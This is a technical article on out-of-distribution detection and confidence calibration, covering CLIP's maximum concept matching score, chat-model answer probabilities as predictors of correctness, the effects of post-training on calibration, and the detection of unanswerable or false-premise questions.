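CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned images. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and training raises the cosine similarity between an image's vector and its caption's vector. To classify a photo with CLIP, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose sentence has the vector most similar to the photo's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled photos.

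Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned these similarities into a detection score called maximum concept matching (MCM). With K class names and cosine similarities $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the score is

$$\text{MCM} = \max_k \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

where τ is a temperature, usually set to 1. Suppose the names are cat, dog and horse. A dog photo has cosines of 0.22, 0.28 and 0.21 with them, and a truck photo has 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19. At τ = 1 the dog scores 0.348 and the truck 0.334. Both scores are close to the minimum of one third, but the dog's is higher. At τ = 0.01 the same cosines give 0.997 and 0.422.

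Ming and colleagues explicitly define a novel photo as one that fits none of the names the user lists, whether or not CLIP has seen similar photos. CLIP probably saw many captioned trucks during training, but truck photos are still novel if "truck" is not on the list. Adding "truck" makes them familiar without any further training, and removing "horse" makes horse photos novel.

Longer lists of class names make detection harder because a novel photo is more likely to resemble one of the named classes. Averaged over four sets of novel photos, MCM's AUROC was 0.998 with ten ImageNet classes, 0.945 with 100 and 0.908 with all 1,000.

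### Maximum concept matching as a detector

MCM scores at τ = 1 can't be calibrated for an accurate classifier. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so with 100 classes the score can't exceed 0.07. In one test with 100 ImageNet classes, the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photos was about 0.011, barely above the lowest possible score of 0.010. The ECE of such scores is almost as large as the classifier's accuracy, yet they separated familiar photos from iNaturalist photos of plants and animals with an AUROC of 0.968.

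The softmax helps here because its output depends only on the differences between the cosines, not on their overall level. These differences are small compared with τ = 1, so the high-temperature approximation derived for ODIN applies, and the score ranks photos by how far the top cosine is above the average of the others. This gap tends to be larger for familiar photos. When Ming and colleagues used the largest cosine without a softmax, the average FPR95 on ImageNet rose from 42.7% to 69.1%. Raising τ from 1 to 10 made little difference in a smaller test, as the approximation predicts.

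For ordinary classifiers, the maximum logit often detects far-OOD inputs better than the softmax score does. Ming and colleagues attribute the difference between these classifiers and CLIP to the training loss. The ordinary loss pushes the true class's logit far above the rest, while CLIP's training leaves the cosines close together. They also proved that, above a certain temperature, applying softmax to the cosines can't increase the share of novel inputs accepted. But the proof assumes that novel photos have similar cosines with all the class names except the best match. Users can't check this assumption before they see those photos.

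The next table compares MCM with scores from a last layer trained on ImageNet labels. The image encoders are the same, and the figures are averages over four sets of novel photos:

| Score | AUROC, smaller CLIP | FPR95, smaller CLIP | AUROC, larger CLIP | FPR95, larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, no training | 0.908 | 42.7% | 0.915 | 38.2% |
| Softmax score, trained last layer | 0.820 | 59.9% | 0.857 | 53.7% |
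| Energy score, trained last layer | 0.923 | 35.9% | 0.935 | 29.4% |

Training the last layer raised the larger model's accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1%, but its softmax score was worse than MCM at detecting novel photos. The energy score from the same layer was better than MCM, so the trained layer still contained the information needed to detect them.

Later methods outperform MCM. One of them, NegLabel, also compares each photo with the names of many things unlike the listed classes. In *OODD*'s comparison, it had an average FPR95 of 25.4% on the same four sets, and adding a dictionary built from the test inputs lowered this to 18.8%. *TTL* (2026) still uses MCM as a base detector and calls its adjustment of the score "calibration", but the adjustment is meant to lower the scores of novel photos, not to make scores match accuracy.

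### Calibration and detection on the same CLIP models

Changes that help CLIP models detect novel inputs don't necessarily improve their calibration. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, measured both properties on 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 44 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. They used MCM for the zero-shot models and the ordinary softmax score for the fine-tuned ones, so comparisons between the two groups reflect the choice of score as well as the training.

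Fine-tuning raised accuracy, but it also raised calibration error on every test set and made some models worse at detecting novel photos. Models first fine-tuned on about 12,000 ImageNet classes were consistently better at detection than those fine-tuned only on the usual 1,000, but no better calibrated. The larger set may include classes that the tests count as novel, which would exaggerate this benefit. Careful selection of the pretraining data also improved detection, but not calibration, for CLIP models with transformer encoders.

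Tu and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models were not always well calibrated before temperature scaling. Those trained on a set of 80 million images were clearly worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers. After temperature scaling, zero-shot models were better calibrated than the other groups of models, even on altered images that were not used to fit the temperature. This is more encouraging than the 2019 finding by Ovadia and colleagues that temperature scaling often failed on strongly distorted images.

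More recent studies examine how adapting CLIP affects calibration or misclassification detection:

- *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines prompt tuning, which learns a better prompt from labelled images. It makes CLIP underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on class names added later. Those later classes are on the list, so this isn't a test of novelty detection.
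- *D-TPT* (2025) reports that adjusting the prompt separately for each test image raises accuracy but worsens calibration, unless the adjustment includes a term designed to prevent this.
- *ViLU* (2025) uses MCM to find wrong answers. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images that CLIP classifies with only 35.8% accuracy, the AUROC was 0.641.

### Do chat models' probabilities predict right answers?

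A language model computes a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the softmax score.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested this on 14 chat models. They used two phrasings of each question from five datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (everyday events), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns). Most models were clearly overconfident. The table shows how well the scores of seven of them separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over datasets and phrasings. OpenAI did not make the logits of its models available:

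| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, answer probability | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | 0.517 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | 0.633 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 0.652 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | – |

This experiment tested misclassification detection, not novelty detection, because every question had a right answer among the options and there was no separate set of unfamiliar questions. The maximum logit was worse than the answer probability at identifying wrong answers for 10 of the 12 models with available logits, which fits the earlier results on finding image classifiers' wrong answers.

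The ranking was useful even without calibrated probabilities. Plaut and colleagues used 20 labelled questions to choose a threshold for each model, and let the model abstain when its confidence fell below the threshold. With 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 60.0 to 65.2.

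More accurate models had a higher AUROC (a correlation of 0.83), but accuracy had no significant correlation with calibration error. Plaut and colleagues expected ranking, but not calibration, to improve as models became more capable. The fourteen models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, are too few to rule out a link between accuracy and calibration. More recently, Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, used answer probabilities to separate right from wrong answers for five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.84, and the largest model had the lowest value, but the samples were small, so the order of the models is uncertain.

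### How does post-training change calibration and ranking?

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. They then post-train it to follow instructions and give better answers, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. OpenAI (2023) found in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on part of MMLU, but that post-training made calibration significantly worse.

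Pretraining encourages calibrated probabilities because its loss is a proper scoring rule. If a sentence continues with "yes" in 60% of cases and "no" in 40%, the loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If training instead rewards right answers and "yes" is correct, moving probability from "no" to "yes" always raises the expected reward, up to a probability of 1. A model that learns to concentrate its probability in this way may do the same on questions it gets wrong.

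In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B became more overconfident when trained on maths problems with automatically checked answers. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured by an ECE that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They also offer a proof that the best solution puts all the probability on a single right response. However, when a question has several right responses, any division of the probability among them earns the same reward, so the proof shows only that the reward permits extreme confidence in one response.

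Other stages of post-training may contribute too. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured the distance between models' outputs and a requested distribution, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For OLMo-2, the distance was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after training on example responses, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. The outputs were therefore becoming less faithful to the requested distribution before reinforcement learning began, although this doesn't test answer calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared two versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was phrased.

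Evaluations can also reward overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

Post-training doesn't have to harm calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's token-level confidence as a reward and reports better calibration without lower accuracy. Ma and colleagues instead had the model state its confidence after its reasoning, and rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. Across five maths benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128, while accuracy matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

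A model's stated confidence can become better calibrated but worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three such methods, including the one from Ma and colleagues. ECE and the Brier score improved during training, but AUROC fell. The models produced only a few different confidence values for each question, which may leave many answers tied. Supervised training before the reinforcement learning roughly doubled the number of values produced and improved all three measures.

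These results don't show exactly how much post-training changes the ranking of token probabilities. Plaut and colleagues concluded that it distorts information about uncertainty without erasing it. But they tested only chat models, so they couldn't measure how much of the ranking was lost.

### Why is novelty hard to define for a language model?

With the cat, dog and horse classifier, anyone can check whether an input's class is on the list. A language model has no fixed list of classes. It can produce almost any answer from its vocabulary, so it can answer an unfamiliar question correctly, whereas the image classifier always mislabels a truck because it has no truck class.

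Comparing questions with a model's training data is difficult because developers often don't disclose the data. OpenAI did not describe how it built GPT-4's dataset, and it found that parts of BIG-bench, a collection of test tasks, had entered the training data by mistake. Dates don't reliably separate seen from unseen material either. Most of GPT-4's pretraining data ended in September 2021, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* notes that a small amount was more recent.

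Even with full access to the training data, researchers would still have to decide what counts as novel. A dataset might give the lengths of both rivers but not include the question "Is the Danube longer than the Amazon?" Whether that question is novel depends on whether they compare wording, topics, facts or the reasoning needed to combine the facts.

Researchers therefore often test questions that have no answer or rest on a false premise. These questions can still be familiar. For example, people have written a great deal about whether there is life after death, so a model may easily produce a fluent answer.

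### Why token probabilities mix wording with fact

In free text, a token can have a low probability because there are several ways to say the same thing. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. One model gives a probability of 0.5 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "It's Canberra" and 0.2 to "The capital is Canberra". Another gives 0.5 to "Canberra" and 0.5 to "Sydney". The highest probability is 0.5 in both models, but only the second model is uncertain about which city is the capital.

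Longer responses also tend to score lower, because the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Five tokens at 0.95 each give 0.77, while 20 give 0.36. Averaging the log-probabilities removes this direct effect of length, but a response can still score low because of its wording. Plaut and colleagues used multiple-choice questions partly to avoid these problems. The semantic entropy method instead samples several responses, groups those with the same meaning and measures uncertainty across the groups.

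### Tests on unanswerable and unfamiliar questions

Token probabilities are poor at detecting many questions that a model shouldn't answer. Wagner tested them on SelfAware, which contains answerable and unanswerable questions, and CREPE, which contains real questions from Reddit, some with false premises. He trained small classifiers on two measures of output confidence, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token. For comparison, he trained others on the models' internal activations. The ranges cover the same five models as before:

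| Task | AUROC, output confidence | AUROC, internal activations |
|---|---|---|
| Right against wrong answers, SelfAware | 0.64–0.84 | 0.59–0.88 |
| Answerable against unanswerable questions, SelfAware | 0.54–0.67 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Sound against false premises, CREPE | 0.50–0.58 | 0.69–0.73 |

The near-perfect results in the second row are misleading because the two kinds of SelfAware question differ in vocabulary. A classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 0.87. On CREPE, where all the questions come from the same forum, the words alone gave only 0.59. Internal activations still did better than output confidence on CREPE, but by much less.

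Output confidence worked much better on questions about invented countries, separating them from questions about prominent real countries with an AUROC of 0.90. This is the closest of Wagner's tests to novelty detection, since the names themselves are unfamiliar. But it covered only one small model, and invented countries are easy to tell apart from famous ones. Together with the CREPE results, it suggests that token probabilities may fall for unfamiliar names but stay high when a familiar-sounding question contains a false assumption.

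As with image classifiers, separate scores for the two problems can help. Wagner set limits of 15% on answering unanswerable questions and 50% on giving wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, a policy with one threshold for answerability and another for correctness kept 75% of the right answers within these limits, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often showed signs that a question had no answer while working through it, but answered anyway. Training may reduce this problem. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), models trained to check for missing information kept a higher token entropy on incomplete problems and abstained more often.

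Tests in other languages need to measure confidence as well as accuracy. OpenAI translated MMLU into languages including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, but reported only GPT-4's accuracy. Those results don't show whether its token probabilities fell in languages where it made more mistakes.
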